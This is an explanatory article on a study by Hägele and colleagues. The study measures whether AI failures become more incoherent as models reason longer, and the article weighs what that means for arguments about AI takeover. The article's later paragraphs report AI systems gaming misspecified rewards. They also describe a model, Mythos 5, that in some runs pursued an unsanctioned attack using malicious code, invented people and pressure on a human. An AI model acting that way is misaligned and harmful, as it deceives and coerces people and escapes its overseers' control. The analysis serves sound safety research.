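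Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In every setting, failures became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder tasks take longer. But even on the same question, a model's errors were more scattered when it happened to reason for longer than usual, although it was right about as often.

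Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less coherent on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a target. As these networks grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

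Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If so, arguments about paperclip maximisers describe an unusual kind of failure. An erratic AI might still blow up a chemical plant, but would struggle to carry out a years-long plan to disempower humanity.

There are three reasons to be careful with this conclusion. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as a model's answers become more consistent. If bias² falls from 10 to 1 and variance falls from 10 to 5, incoherence rises from 50% to 83%. The models tested are also much weaker than those of late 2026. Finally, the tasks had clear right answers that the training already rewarded, so the models had little room to learn the wrong goal, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge. Where developers reward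 the wrong thing, an AI can learn to put a bucket over its head or to finish its task at a stranger's expense, and Hägele and colleagues worry that the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve.

The measure also compares separate attempts and doesn't capture how purposeful each one is. Suppose an unsanctioned attack scores 1, good conduct scores 0, and the 43 runs of Mythos 5 count as repeats of one task. The model misbehaved in 9 runs, or 21%. The bias² is then 0.21², or 0.04, and the variance is 0.21 × 0.79, or 0.17, so the incoherence is about 79% and the incident was mostly noise by this measure. Yet in its worst run, the model kept up a plan that included malicious code, invented people and pressure on a human. With this scoring, any misbehaviour that occurs in fewer than half of a model's runs will count as mostly incoherent, however well organised it is.

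When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. They point out that this works for exam questions but seldom for actions in the world, because an agent usually can't undo what it has done and try again. The result also means that a method that made AIs more reliable would help them pursue any goal more reliably, including a wrong one. If a much stronger system behaved erratically, that would give some protection against plans that must go right every day for years, but very little against an attack that has to work only once.
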